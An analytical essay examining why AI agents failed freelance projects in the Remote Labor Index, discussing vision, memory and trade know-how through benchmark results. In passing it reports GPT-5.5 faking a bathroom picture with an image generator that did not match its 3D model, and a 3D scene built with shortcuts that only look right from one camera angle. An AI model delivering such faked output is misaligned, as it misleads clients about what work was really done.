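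Graham Neubig, who studies AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Washington Post (2026) that chatbots usually write code even for product images, which a person would make in 3D software, because their training has made them best at text and programming. Neubig added that code is either right or wrong, while visual design is subjective. An agent can find a bug by running its program, but it gets no error message when a logo looks amateurish.

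### Reading the client's drawing

One RLI client supplied a hand-drawn floor plan and wanted a digital version. The Post printed the best AI system's attempt beside the professional's. The AI's plan looked plausible but had much less detail, and the Post called it "completely wrong."

The brief for the apartment with three bathroom designs shows how much reading such a job can take. The official survey drawing labels each room with a number and an area, and the brief explains that room 26 is the kitchen, 26a the living room and 26b the veranda. It also mentions a door between the living room and the veranda, shown in a separate image of measurements. The freelancer has to combine all this to trace the plan to scale, with the walls, doors and windows lined up. A mistake in the tracing would carry over into every later plan.

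A July 2026 test suggests how a plan can be plausible and still wrong. In *When Should a Network Emit Geometry, and When Should It Detect It?*, researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a successor to the Google model in the RLI, trace 200 floor plans of single homes and write down the coordinates of every wall, door and window. They scored the walls from 0 to 1, giving credit for real walls and subtracting for invented ones. The model scored 0.811 when a wall could be somewhat out of place and still count, but only 0.472 when the researchers cut the tolerance by 70%. So the model found most of the walls but put many of them slightly out of place. A builder would notice these errors, but someone glancing at the plan would easily miss them.

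The test was harsh in some ways, since the original pictures were only 256 pixels in size before enlargement and the model had one attempt, with no chance to compare its tracing with the original. An agent with a good scan and time to check its work might do better. But the RLI's agents used older models, and a client's hand drawing is probably messier than a computer-generated plan. The result also fits the failed RLI plan only loosely, because shifting a few walls slightly would not make a plan completely wrong.

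### Keeping a shape the same from every side

The house that changed from one 3D view to the next is weaker evidence of poor vision, because the agent may have had an image generator draw each view separately. Building one 3D model would have kept the views consistent, but the agent would have had to get the shape right, and AI models are still poor at working out a solid shape from pictures.

Tests in computer-aided design (CAD), which engineers use to draw machine parts, show this weakness fairly clearly. On the BenchCAD 2.0 leaderboard, leading AI models rebuild parts from four pictures taken from different sides. None scores above 0.59, according to *CADMAGEDDON* (2026), which presents a system that scores 0.933 on the same parts. Instead of the pictures, that system gets each part as a mesh, a surface of small triangles with exact coordinates, and it has special tools for viewing the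 part and detecting its features. Without those tools, its underlying model, the fairly small Qwen3.8-27B, still scored 0.790 in the better of two attempts.

A small model given exact coordinates thus did better than much larger models given pictures. This is close to the experiment of replacing a client's images with an accurate description, and it suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out the shape from the pictures. However, the test covered only 23 parts, and a mesh can contain details that the four pictures hide. *CADBench* (2026) also found that systems working from meshes were much more accurate than systems working from a single picture, but noted that a single picture is ambiguous, which would make the task hard for a person too.

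Building a single 3D model doesn't guarantee consistency either. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 223 jobs in Blender, a free 3D program. The jobs include renovation proposals, product launches and game assets, so they resemble the RLI's projects more than machine parts do. An AI evaluator rendered each finished scene from eight new angles, and AI judges marked it against about 12 pass-or-fail criteria. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 42.2% of the jobs.

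GPT-6 Astra failed a task that required showing two people inspecting a soybean field. The people are visible from the camera position it chose, but they vanish when the evaluator views the scene from the side. Fang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that work from only one angle. The scene might have satisfied a client who looked only at the submitted picture, but not one who had ordered a usable 3D file. In a scene by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, a person who should be lying on the grass floats above it. This fault is visible in the submitted picture, so the agent could have found it without changing the camera angle.

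In BlenderWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 65.5 out of 100 on jobs that came with pictures or videos and 71.7 on jobs described only in text. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher on the jobs with pictures or videos, 80.7 against 78.6. If reading the client's pictures were the main obstacle, both models should have scored lower on those jobs. The jobs also differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that, for the newest model, reading references is no longer harder than building from them.

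### The happiness dashboard

The client for the World Happiness Report project wanted a web page where visitors could explore why some countries score higher than others. A map had to shade each country by its score and show the country's name and exact score when a visitor pointed at it or clicked. A second chart had to break the score down into its components and highlight the country selected on the map. The page also had to be easy to use, with a design that suited the theme of happiness.

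An agent can do all of this by writing code, without an image generator or 3D software. The Post found that the AI dashboards looked adequate at first glance, but some countries were missing data for no apparent reason, text overlapped, and legends had the wrong colors or none.

None of these faults has to stop the page from loading or produce an error message. The Post doesn't explain what caused them, but each can easily arise in code that runs without problems:

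| Fault | A common cause | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Countries without data | The spreadsheet has "United States" and the map file has "United States of America," so the program finds no score for the country | Look for blank countries on the map, or print a list of the names that didn't match |
| Overlapping text | The labels take up more room in the browser than the code allows for | Look at the page, or have the browser report the position and size of every label |
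| Wrong legend colors | The code sets the colors of the map and the legend separately, and the two settings differ | Compare the legend with the map, or compare the two settings in the code |

A person who studies the page for a minute can find all of these problems without understanding any code. An agent that only rereads its code has to suspect each problem in advance and think of a way to test for it. The overlap is especially hard to find by reading the code, because it may state where a label starts but leave the browser to work out how much space the label fills. Anyone looking at the map would notice the large blank area left by the missing countries, but an agent with no vision could also have found the problem by counting how many countries had received a score. Some of the failure therefore came from not checking, by eye or by any other means.

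Mazeika and colleagues show one successful data visualization, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and comment that simple web visualizations that only require writing code are well within agents' capabilities. The caption doesn't identify the brief, and the Post doesn't name the agents whose dashboards it criticized, so we can't tell whether Sonnet succeeded on the happiness project where others failed, or on an easier one. In either case, the faulty dashboards suggest that the comment is too generous, because an agent may need to look at a visualization to get it right even if building it only requires code.

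Mazeika and colleagues added a passage to Sonnet's instructions telling it to take screenshots of its files and inspect them for quality, to make use of the model's visual reasoning. GPT-5's instructions for the same desktop setup had no such passage. Sonnet completed five projects and GPT-5 completed two, but the extra instruction may not have contributed to this difference, since the models are different and the numbers are tiny.

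### Finding a fault and fixing it

Agents may be able to repair faults that they fail to notice. *VisAudit* (Liu, Kahirov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by introducing one, two or three faults into correct charts, producing 1,900 faulty versions. Several of the faults resemble those in the happiness dashboards, such as a missing legend, a missing set of data or a color that contradicts the description. The agents could read and change the code, run it and look at the new chart any number of times. They also had the correct data and a written summary of what the chart should show.

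Each agent worked on every faulty chart twice, once with a description of the faults and once without. The table gives the percentage of charts that each model repaired completely, for four of the seven models. The last two columns cover the 40 charts whose only fault was a missing legend.

| Model | All charts, told the faults | All charts, not told | Missing legend, told | Missing legend, not told |
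|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.0% | 47.4% | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.1% | 45.6% | 77.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 30.8% | 77.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.2% | 27.7% | 75.0% | 15.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most useful of these for explaining the RLI's results, because Anthropic released it in October 2025 as a smaller model in the same family as Sonnet 4.5. It repaired twice as many charts when it was told what was wrong. For missing legends, it repaired nearly three times as many, although adding a legend usually takes a line or two of code. An agent like this could easily deliver a dashboard with a fault that it was able to fix.

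Agents can also miss faults for reasons other than poor vision. When Liu and colleagues removed the written summary, the share of charts that Google's Gemma 4 repaired fell from 39.7% to 13.1%, even though it still had the chart, the code and the data. The agents seem to have found many of the faults by comparing the chart with a detailed description of it, which a freelancer's client rarely supplies. The faults were also in other people's charts rather than the agents' own, and Liu and colleagues didn't test any company's most capable model.

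Agents also changed charts that had nothing wrong with them. Of 300 such charts, the most restrained model left 72.0% alone and the least restrained only 32.7%. Telling an agent to look harder could therefore lead it to damage good work. In BlenderWorld, the agents that looked at their scenes most often were not the best. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro viewed 33.9 images per job and averaged 51.3 points, while GPT-6 Astra viewed 15.0 and averaged 79.9. Fang and colleagues caution that these totals don't show how well each agent used what it saw. A better model may need fewer looks because it makes fewer mistakes.

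*Vision2Web* (2026) describes similar problems in web development, where agents fail to turn fine visual details into precise layouts. The small errors add up on sites with several pages, partly because the agents have no reliable way to check their own work.

The Center for AI Safety found the same weakness when it tried to replace the RLI's human judges with an agent. The AI judge opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would and decided whether the AI's work was acceptable. The researchers set its strictness so that it passed roughly 3% of earlier models' work, about as much as the human judges had. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. If the human verdicts were right, more than half of the work it passed from each model was unacceptable.

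The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because it couldn't operate professional software well enough to examine the files. For example, the judge would have had to open the 3D model to discover that GPT-5.5 had faked a bathroom picture with an image generator. This failure again involves both vision and other abilities. It also limits how much a second agent can help as a critic, since a critic may find enough faults to improve a deliverable and still approve work that a client would reject.

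### GPT-5 with a command line and with a desktop

GPT-5 completed four projects (1.7%) when it worked from a command line and two (0.8%) when it used a desktop. This is the study's only comparison that bears on vision, and the result is what we would expect if models have trouble reading a screen.

But six successes are far too few to show which setup is better. If each success were equally likely to come from either setup, a split at least as uneven as four to two would still occur 69% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 1.7% and 0.8%, the researchers would have needed about 2,800 projects for each setup, nearly 12 times as many as they had. The Elo scores also take failed work into account, which makes them more sensitive to small differences, and they were almost the same, at 436.7 for the command line and 431.6 for the desktop. With a gap that small,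 judges would prefer the command-line version's work about 51% of the time.

The desktop version tested more than reading a screen, because the agent could also type commands and edit files directly. It may have done much of its work without looking at the screen. A desktop makes an agent with weak vision find small buttons, but it also makes it easier for the agent to open a finished drawing and see what it looks like.

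### How general the weakness is

Brand and Burnham were not surprised by the low scores on the RLI, partly because AI models in general were weaker at tasks involving images and other media than at text. Tests from the fall of 2026, using questions that require no professional skill, show that much newer models still have this weakness.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers wrote the questions in groups of four close variants, basing each group on a question that at least one of five models had gotten wrong in the spring of 2026. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.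 When models had to answer every variant correctly on every try, the same five averaged 85.8%.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. This would make sense if the tokens representing the picture lacked the needed information, since longer reasoning can't supply it. The 73% figure doesn't apply to AI mistakes in general, because it depends partly on how many of the questions include pictures, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models had gotten wrong.

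A large project requires many correct observations, so even an agent with 97% accuracy can often make a mistake somewhere. If it had to make 30 observations and got each right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would make no mistakes in only 40% of attempts. Agents can catch and correct some of their mistakes, and most things in a client's files are easier to read than a trick question. Still, the accumulation of small errors may help explain why a model that describes a photograph impressively can fail at a floor plan with dozens of walls, doors and measurements.

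People lead by much more when a question requires judging a situation from what is visible. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about images and short videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked sedans. Many of the researchers work at Scale AI, so this test isn't fully independent of the RLI. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. Without the images and videos, it got only 6.6% right, so it could not have gotten far by guessing from the wording.

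Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, 41% to missing something a viewer has to infer, such as an event before the picture was taken, and only 5% to faulty logic. The share for perception was high even though they had thrown out questions that only tested sharp eyesight. In questions about what is physically possible or within reach, most failures came from misjudging size and fit. An agent with that weakness would have trouble with the RLI's furniture layouts, where a sofa must not block a door. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on skills such as reading text in images, counting and following objects, also found consistent weaknesses in tasks people find easy.

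None of these tests includes any of the six agents from October 2025. They are still relevant, because those older models probably shared a weakness that later and generally better models still have. But the tests don't show how many of the 240 projects failed because of it.

### What has improved since October 2025

Models have gotten much better at building things in 3D. In BlenderWorld, Claude Opus 4.8 met every criterion on 5.4% of the jobs, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, did so on 25.6%. OpenAI's models went from 15.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 42.2% with GPT-6 Astra. An AI model also judged these jobs, and the Center for AI Safety's experience with its own judge suggests that the percentages may be too high, though that judge ranked the models in roughly the right order.

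Models have also become much better at answering questions about pictures. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. The earliest models in both tests are from 2026, so the scores don't show any progress made in the months right after the RLI's release.

The Center for AI Safety saw improvement in the RLI's own projects when it compared the work of three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The newer models drew visibly more accurate floor plans for the apartment and made more detailed 3D models. Their animations for the tree-care company were smoother and matched the voice-over better. Fable 5's engagement ring was far better than earlier attempts, but a jeweler would not accept its crudely rounded prongs. People would also have rejected the model's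 apartment designs and tree-care video.

If weak vision held the agents back in 2025, models with better vision should complete more projects. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 fit this pattern. Fable 5 scored 34.5% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, compared with 23.5% for Opus 4.8, and completed nearly twice as many RLI projects. But Fable 5 is also stronger in many other ways, and the researchers let it spend up to three times as much on each project, so better vision may explain only part of its lead.

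## Missing long-term memory: what it could and could not explain

Hendrycks and Hausenloy also blamed missing long-term memory. A forgotten instruction is harder to recognize in a finished file than a misplaced wall, because an agent can leave something out for many other reasons. How much forgetting could have mattered depends on where an agent stores information while it works and for how long.

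### Where an agent can hold information

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, hold what it learned from its training data, such as how to write code or what a floor plan usually looks like. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so they don't store anything a client tells an agent, even over a full day of work.

A language model can use information it didn't learn in training only if that information is in its context window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes language models as stateless, meaning that they start from scratch for each output. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because software resends the earlier messages with each new one. An agent's scaffold does the same with the brief, the commands the agent has run, their results and any screenshots, so the window fills up as the job goes on. GPT-4o, an OpenAI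 model from 2024, had a window of 128,000 tokens, while a 500,000-word book would take about 670,000 at roughly four characters per token.

An agent can also keep information outside the model, in a file or database. It might write down the width of a bathroom and open the note an hour later. But the model can use the note only once its contents are back in the context window, so the agent has to write down the right information, look for it at the right time and then act on it.

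### When a job outgrows the window

Text fills a context window slowly, but screenshots and long command results can fill it within one job. Anthropic describes several remedies in a guide for developers. With compaction, a summary of the work so far replaces the full record. Software can also clear the results of old commands, since the agent can often run them again, and the agent can save notes to files and look them up later. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines compaction with notes that last between sessions.

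Each remedy can cause its own errors. A summary may record that the agent measured the bathroom but omit the measurements. If software clears what the agent saw in a site photo, the agent may not realize it should open the photo again. A search of saved notes can miss the right note because it is worded differently, or return a measurement the client has since corrected.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an event that drops out of the context window is lost for good. That holds for a model with only its window, but an agent with a computer can reopen the client's files and its own drawings. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends keeping complete logs in cheap storage and shorter summaries for everyday use. It also describes MemGPT, which borrows a method from operating systems. MemGPT keeps what the model currently needs in the window and moves everything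 else to slower storage until the model needs it.

### Memory within a project and across projects

Even an agent with perfect long-term memory would have started each RLI project with nothing relevant to recall, unless someone had first given it other jobs to learn from. Each project was a single commission with a complete brief, no feedback and no earlier job for the same client, so the agent had no past preferences to remember, such as which colors a restaurant owner rejected last time. The desktop agents also had a default limit of one hour, far shorter than the gaps of days over which Hendrycks and colleagues mostly tested long-term memory.

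Missing memory across projects can therefore explain the failures only indirectly. The professionals' advantage came partly from know-how they had gained in many earlier jobs. Hausenloy's point about remembering feedback over days and weeks applies to ordinary employment, but not to this study, because the agents received no feedback.

Memory lapses within a project could explain the failures more directly. An agent might forget that the client wanted dimensions in feet, or give a house a different roof in the second drawing. Hendrycks and colleagues count this mainly as working memory. GPT-5 scored poorly on the visual part of working memory but earned full marks on the text part. The text tests use only short lists of words or digits, though, so a model with full marks may still be unable to keep dozens of files consistent.

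Forgetting within a project would most likely show up as incomplete work or inconsistencies. At most about half of the deliverables had one or both of these faults, and many of those cases probably had other causes.

Mazeika and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unusually large amount of context, with context management for more than a million tokens. On the advice of early users, they also told the model to keep its thoughts in the context window and not write too many notes to files. Sonnet's five successes are too few to show whether the extra context helped modestly, but it clearly didn't remove the main obstacle.

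### The apartment brief as a test

The apartment project is a good case for studying forgetting because its bathroom designs, furniture layouts and technical plans depend on one another. Mazeika and colleagues' version of the brief calls for at least 28 files, even if the three bathrooms share one 3D file and one wall finish.

Several details have to carry over between files. The official plan is metric, but the furniture layouts and the toilet installation plan need feet and inches. Each of the three bathrooms needs a wall-hung toilet where the client indicated, and the installation plan has to show it in the same place. The lighting and electrical plans have to suit the chosen furniture layout, so an agent that forgot where it had put the bed could easily place a reading light on the wrong wall.

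Still, the client's material would not have filled the window. The brief is only about 300 words, and the Center for AI Safety lists 12 input files. If each were an image that took 4,096 tokens, like the 1,024-pixel picture described earlier, they would need about 49,000 tokens, less than half of GPT-4o's window. The agent's own work takes up more room, since about 20 screenshots of the same size would fill the rest of that window. A million-token window would hold more than 200. A desktop agent with a small window could therefore lose early information on this project if its software handled old screenshots badly.

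The pattern of mistakes across the files would help to tell forgetting from misreading. If an agent overlooked the door between the living room and the veranda, the door would be missing from the tracing and from everything based on it. If the agent drew the door in the tracing but left it out of the fourth furniture layout, forgetting would be a better explanation. However, an agent that asks an image generator for each layout separately can also lose the door without forgetting anything.

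The way an agent works also affects how much it needs to remember. An architect usually draws the walls once and reuses that drawing for every later plan. An agent can do the same by storing the wall coordinates in one file that its code reads for each plan. It then doesn't need to remember where the veranda door is, and if it corrects a wall, every plan changes too. An agent that redraws the apartment for each plan has to remember much more.

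The 3D model that GPT-5.5 made for this project in 2026 was misshapen and had no surface textures, according to the Center for AI Safety. GPT-5.5 also faked a bathroom picture that didn't match the 3D model. The mismatch might look like forgetting, but remembering the 3D model perfectly would not have made it presentable.

### Whether longer projects fail more often

If long jobs overload an agent's memory, success should fall as jobs get longer. Researchers often assume such a decline when they measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures length by how long a task takes a human expert, regardless of how long the AI takes. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

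To find the horizon, METR (2026) has each model attempt about 230 tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. The formula, rearranged to avoid logarithms, is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t grows. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, the chance drops to one third on tasks twice as long as the horizon and to one fifth on tasks four times as long.

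The Center for AI Safety checked for this decline when it tested newer agents on the RLI in 2026. It grouped the projects by the hours professionals had reported and found that success stayed level or rose slightly as the hours increased. METR's formula can't describe a flat line at a low success rate, because the curve is flat only when β is zero, and the formula then predicts 50% success on every task. The best of these agents, Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8% of the projects.

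This counts against the simplest version of the memory explanation. With β at 1, an agent that completed 30% of two-hour projects would complete less than 2% of fifty-hour projects, and a decline that steep should have been visible. A gentler decline could have been missed, because only about 200 projects have reported hours, and Fable 5 probably completed around 32 of those. If we split the 200 or so projects into four equal groups by length, chance alone would typically shift each group's success rate by about five percentage points, so we could easily miss a drop from 20% on the shortest projects to 12% on the longest.

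Human hours are also a poor measure of how much an agent has to remember. The earbud project took the freelancer 60 hours, but its brief has only a few requirements, and much of that time probably went to shaping and rendering the models. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Transcribing music can be quick for a skilled professional but still too hard for the agents. When such different kinds of work are mixed, the overall success rate could stay level as projects get longer, even if it fell with length within each kind.

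METR doesn't count every long job as a long task. It treats solving 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide up the work. Its typical long task is fixing a complicated program, which requires memory because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Six furniture layouts, by contrast, need the same walls but are otherwise mostly independent, so the sixth may be no harder than the first.

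METR's results come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less (METR, 2026), while half of the RLI's projects took 11.5 hours or more. Success varied widely even among software tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

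The level line also comes from agents that probably handled a full context window better than the RLI's first agents did. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code, which includes compaction, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. If long projects overloaded the agents of 2025, better software may have solved the problem by 2026. The older scores can't show whether long projects were a problem, because 25 successes among six agents are too few to reveal any trend with length.

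### How well agents use what they have learned

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' memory more directly, using 701 tasks that span several sessions and have later steps that depend on earlier ones. In the shopping tasks, an agent buys six products in separate sessions, and each must suit the earlier purchases. For example, a stand must be large enough for a 75-inch television. In the travel tasks, new people join a group trip one at a time. One may want dinner with another traveler, Rebecca, on the second day, and someone else may want a hotel rated at least two levels above hers.

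An agent could receive the full records of its earlier sessions, or use software that stored notes or searched those records for relevant passages. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some combinations of agent and memory method completed.

| Model and memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Math | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full history | 12% | 0% | 2% | 20% | 45% | 16% |
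| Small GPT-5 model, full history | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% |
| Small GPT-5 model, stored notes (Mem0) | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| Small GPT-5 model, keyword search (BM25) | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% | 17% |

Sonnet 4.5's results are especially relevant because it was one of the RLI's six agents. It made 79% of the individual purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the sets. If every purchase had an independent 79% chance of being right, it would have completed about 24% of the sets. We would expect a lower figure like this if later purchases, which depend on more earlier ones, went wrong more often. In every kind of task, success declined as the chain of dependent sessions grew longer.

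The stored notes and searches helped most with web research, where a single session could produce more than 120,000 tokens. Keyword search raised the small GPT-5 model's success rate there from 6% to 28%. In shopping, none of the added memory systems helped it complete a noticeable number of sets. He and colleagues suggest that these systems return shortened or rearranged information and that the agents had no training in using them. They found that some agents had failed to retain the information they needed, while others had it but failed to use it.

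The low scores overstate the problem of memory, because the tasks are hard in other ways. Each traveler's plan has 30 places to fill, and an agent with a perfect record of everyone's wishes could still get the combinations wrong. The math and physics problems are also hard because they come from research papers. Comparing these agents with ones given exactly the facts they needed at each step would show how much of the failure was due to memory.

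An agent can also ignore information that is already in its context window. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a test of customer support, computer administration and personal assistance, found in a pilot that agents had the correct fact in context but failed to act on it in 45% to 53% of cases. Its hardest tasks change a fact partway through, so the agent must use the latest version. A larger window would not help an agent that overlooks what is already there. On the RLI, the same weakness could have made agents miss instructions in a brief they had just read.

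Tests that only check recall can miss an agent's failure to use what it has learned. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tests with one long, continuous input from tests that spread information over separate sessions. LoCoMo is the second kind, with questions about conversations spanning 19 sessions. Agents with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores did poorly on MemoryArena, where they had to act on what they had learned.

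Other recent tests cover related weaknesses. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) has 400 tasks in which an agent must fill in the details of a command using facts scattered across long conversation histories, which total 2,029 sessions. Human checkers found that 91.3% of the tasks were impossible without that history. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) also tests whether agents stop using facts that a user has since changed. Freelancers need to do this whenever a client revises an order, but no client revised an order in the RLI.

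### What notes and compression achieve

File-based memory was already available when the RLI came out. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a folder where it can create, read, edit and delete notes that remain after a conversation ends. Claude loads a note only when it needs one, which leaves more of the context window free for the current step.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that combining this tool with automatic clearing of old material from the window improved performance on a test of complicated searches by 39%. Clearing alone improved it by 29%. If these are relative gains, adding the notes raised performance only about 8% above the level reached with clearing alone, so most of the benefit came from removing old material. In another test, a web search of 100 turns, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish jobs that would otherwise have failed because the window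 filled up. Anthropic chose and ran these tests, and searching is different from designing a bathroom. But the results show that a full window could stop an agent of that period, and that fairly simple software could prevent this.

By April 2026, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* offered notes that carry over between sessions and that several agents can share. Models can also keep very long jobs on track. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in 30 hours the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it so that a computer can check every step. Formal proofs suit an agent with imperfect memory unusually well, because earlier results stay in the files and the checker rejects any step that doesn't fit them. A furniture layout has no such checker to reject it if the veranda door disappears.

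A critic can partly make up for missing long-term memory. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that checks each deliverable against the brief, so it can catch a requirement that the first agent forgot during a long job.

### Whether notes can replace stored memory

Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as workarounds. They compare a model without long-term memory to a person with amnesia, who has to learn the situation again in every interaction. An agent can find a fact by searching a database, but it first needs some sign that a useful fact is there. In their framework, a model with real memory applies a user's preferences "consistently and unprompted over time." A designer who has worked with a client for a year will leave the colors the client dislikes out of the first draft without looking anything up.

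They suggest changing the model itself instead, by adding an adapter, a small set of additional weights that could keep adjusting as the agent works, so that experience would affect everything the model does. MemoryArena gives this view some support, since notes and searches often did no better than the plain history, and the agents had trouble using the retrieved information in their reasoning.

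One reply is that people also rely on outside records. Architects don't memorize every wall of an apartment, and clients have no reason to care whether a measurement came from memory or a file. Agents may also have done poorly with notes because they lacked practice using them. Training agents and memory systems together, as He and colleagues recommend, could make agents better at using notes without changing any weights during a job. And storing information in the weights might not help an agent that ignores a fact it already has.

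I find this reply convincing for a single freelance project like those in the RLI, because the agent can reopen the brief, the client's files and its own drawings. It is less convincing for months of work with one employer, where an agent might not know which of thousands of notes are relevant to the current task.

Even then, files have practical advantages. Anthropic points out that developers can export the notes and control what an agent keeps. A client who wants a freelancer's agent to forget a confidential plan can have the file deleted, which would be much harder if the plan had become part of the model's weights. But a mistaken note can mislead an agent on every later job. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* therefore recommends restricting what can enter long-term storage and keeping an agent's rough guesses out of it.

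## Job know-how: what freelancers learn by working and agents did not

Without job know-how, an agent with excellent vision and perfect memory of the brief could still deliver work that no professional would send to a client. Job know-how includes trade knowledge and employer knowledge. Trade knowledge is knowing how professionals in a field deliver work, such as which file format a sign maker needs or when a logo looks finished. Employer knowledge is knowing what a particular client or company wants, such as which colors it avoids or how much detail it likes in a chart.

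AI models can learn a lot of trade knowledge from their training data, but employer knowledge is much harder for them to get because most of it exists only in employees' heads and private files.

### What the professionals knew

The RLI tested mostly knowledge of the trade, rather than knowledge of a particular client. Mazeika and colleagues chose categories in which most jobs are separate projects, not long-term contracts that would let a freelancer get to know a client. When a brief was unclear or lacked materials, they went back to the freelancer and filled the gap. Judges evaluated the work as a reasonable client would, so one client's personal taste, such as a dislike of purple, was unlikely to make a deliverable fail unless the brief mentioned it.

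The tasks in the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, another test of professional work, are well defined and fairly self-contained. In Brand and Burnham's view, high scores on these tests would therefore not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

The professionals had plenty of trade knowledge. They averaged 2,341 hours and 89 jobs on Upwork, which is more than a year of full-time work. These averages cover everyone the researchers recruited, including people whose projects were not among the final 240, and a few very busy freelancers may have raised them. Still, a typical freelancer had probably seen dozens of clients accept work, ask for changes or complain.

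It's hard to say how much of the professionals' success came from this experience. Giving the same briefs to people who could use the software but had never freelanced would help answer this. If they also failed most of the projects, job know-how would be a strong candidate for what the agents lacked.

The agents had no practice comparable to the training the study's judges received. Mazeika and colleagues write that judging the deliverables often requires on-the-job learning. The judges watched training videos and read guidance, and the researchers checked their work and revised the instructions until they agreed at least 85% of the time on a random subset of projects.

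### Pixel images instead of vector files

The judges' training materials warned about AI work that used pixel images where the brief required vector graphics. A pixel image is a grid of colored dots, while a vector file describes shapes, such as a curve between two points. A vector logo stays sharp at any size, but if a shop prints a logo 1,024 pixels wide across a two-meter banner, each pixel is about two millimeters wide and the edges look jagged.

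The warning was about projects that explicitly required vector graphics, so the agents had been told what was needed. Their models could very likely have explained why, even though this looks like a beginner's mistake.

The agents may not have known how to make a good logo in the required vector format. The command-line agents' image generator produces pixel images. They could also write a vector file directly, because the common SVG format is text that lists shapes, and the judges' viewer could open it. But pictures that agents draw with code often look crude, so an agent might have to choose between an attractive logo in the wrong format and a crude one in the right format. A designer would draw the logo in a vector program, or have software trace a pixel image and then clean up the outlines by hand.

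### Missing source files

Some deliverables lacked source files, the editable files used to make the finished work. A poster's source file might keep the text and pictures on separate layers, so the client can change the date next year without paying for a new poster.

Leaving out source files was a failure to follow instructions if the brief required them. If it didn't, a professional might have included them anyway, because clients often need them later. However, the study's instructions discouraged this by limiting agents to the deliverables described and requiring command-line agents to keep extra files out of the output folder.

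Sometimes an agent may have had no useful source file to hand over, because an image generator usually returns one flat picture without layers. An experienced designer would think of this before starting and choose a method that leaves an editable file. Researchers could check whether an agent plans ahead like this by asking it, before it begins, which files the client will need and how it will make them. If the agent answered well but its deliverable was still bad, that would mean it had the knowledge and didn't apply it.

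### Work that fits the brief and still looks unprofessional

The strongest sign of missing trade knowledge is the amateurish work that led Mazeika and colleagues to give up on checklists.

Upwork took the opposite approach in its own test of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, the company took 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed and had experts write 5 to 20 criteria for each. The experts sorted the criteria into critical, important, optional and "pitfall," and a job counted as complete only if it met every critical and important one. Under this rule, an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 12 critical or important criteria would complete only 54% of the jobs.

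Experts can write down many of a trade's conventions this way, along with the mistakes beginners make. A criterion for whether an illustration looks childish is much harder to write. A designer who has spent years seeing good and bad work may recognize the problem immediately but be unable to state a rule.

Agents seem to have some of this ability to recognize poor work. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge was too lenient, but it rejected more than four-fifths of GPT-5.5's deliverables. Some of those rejections may have had little to do with good taste. But the result suggests an agent can often tell that work is not good enough when it has a professional example to compare with, which the agents doing the projects did not have.

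### Why a model does not learn from a job

A freelancer who learns that a logo must be a vector file will probably remember it for the next client. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so it would need either notes or further training from a developer to use the same requirement on a later job.

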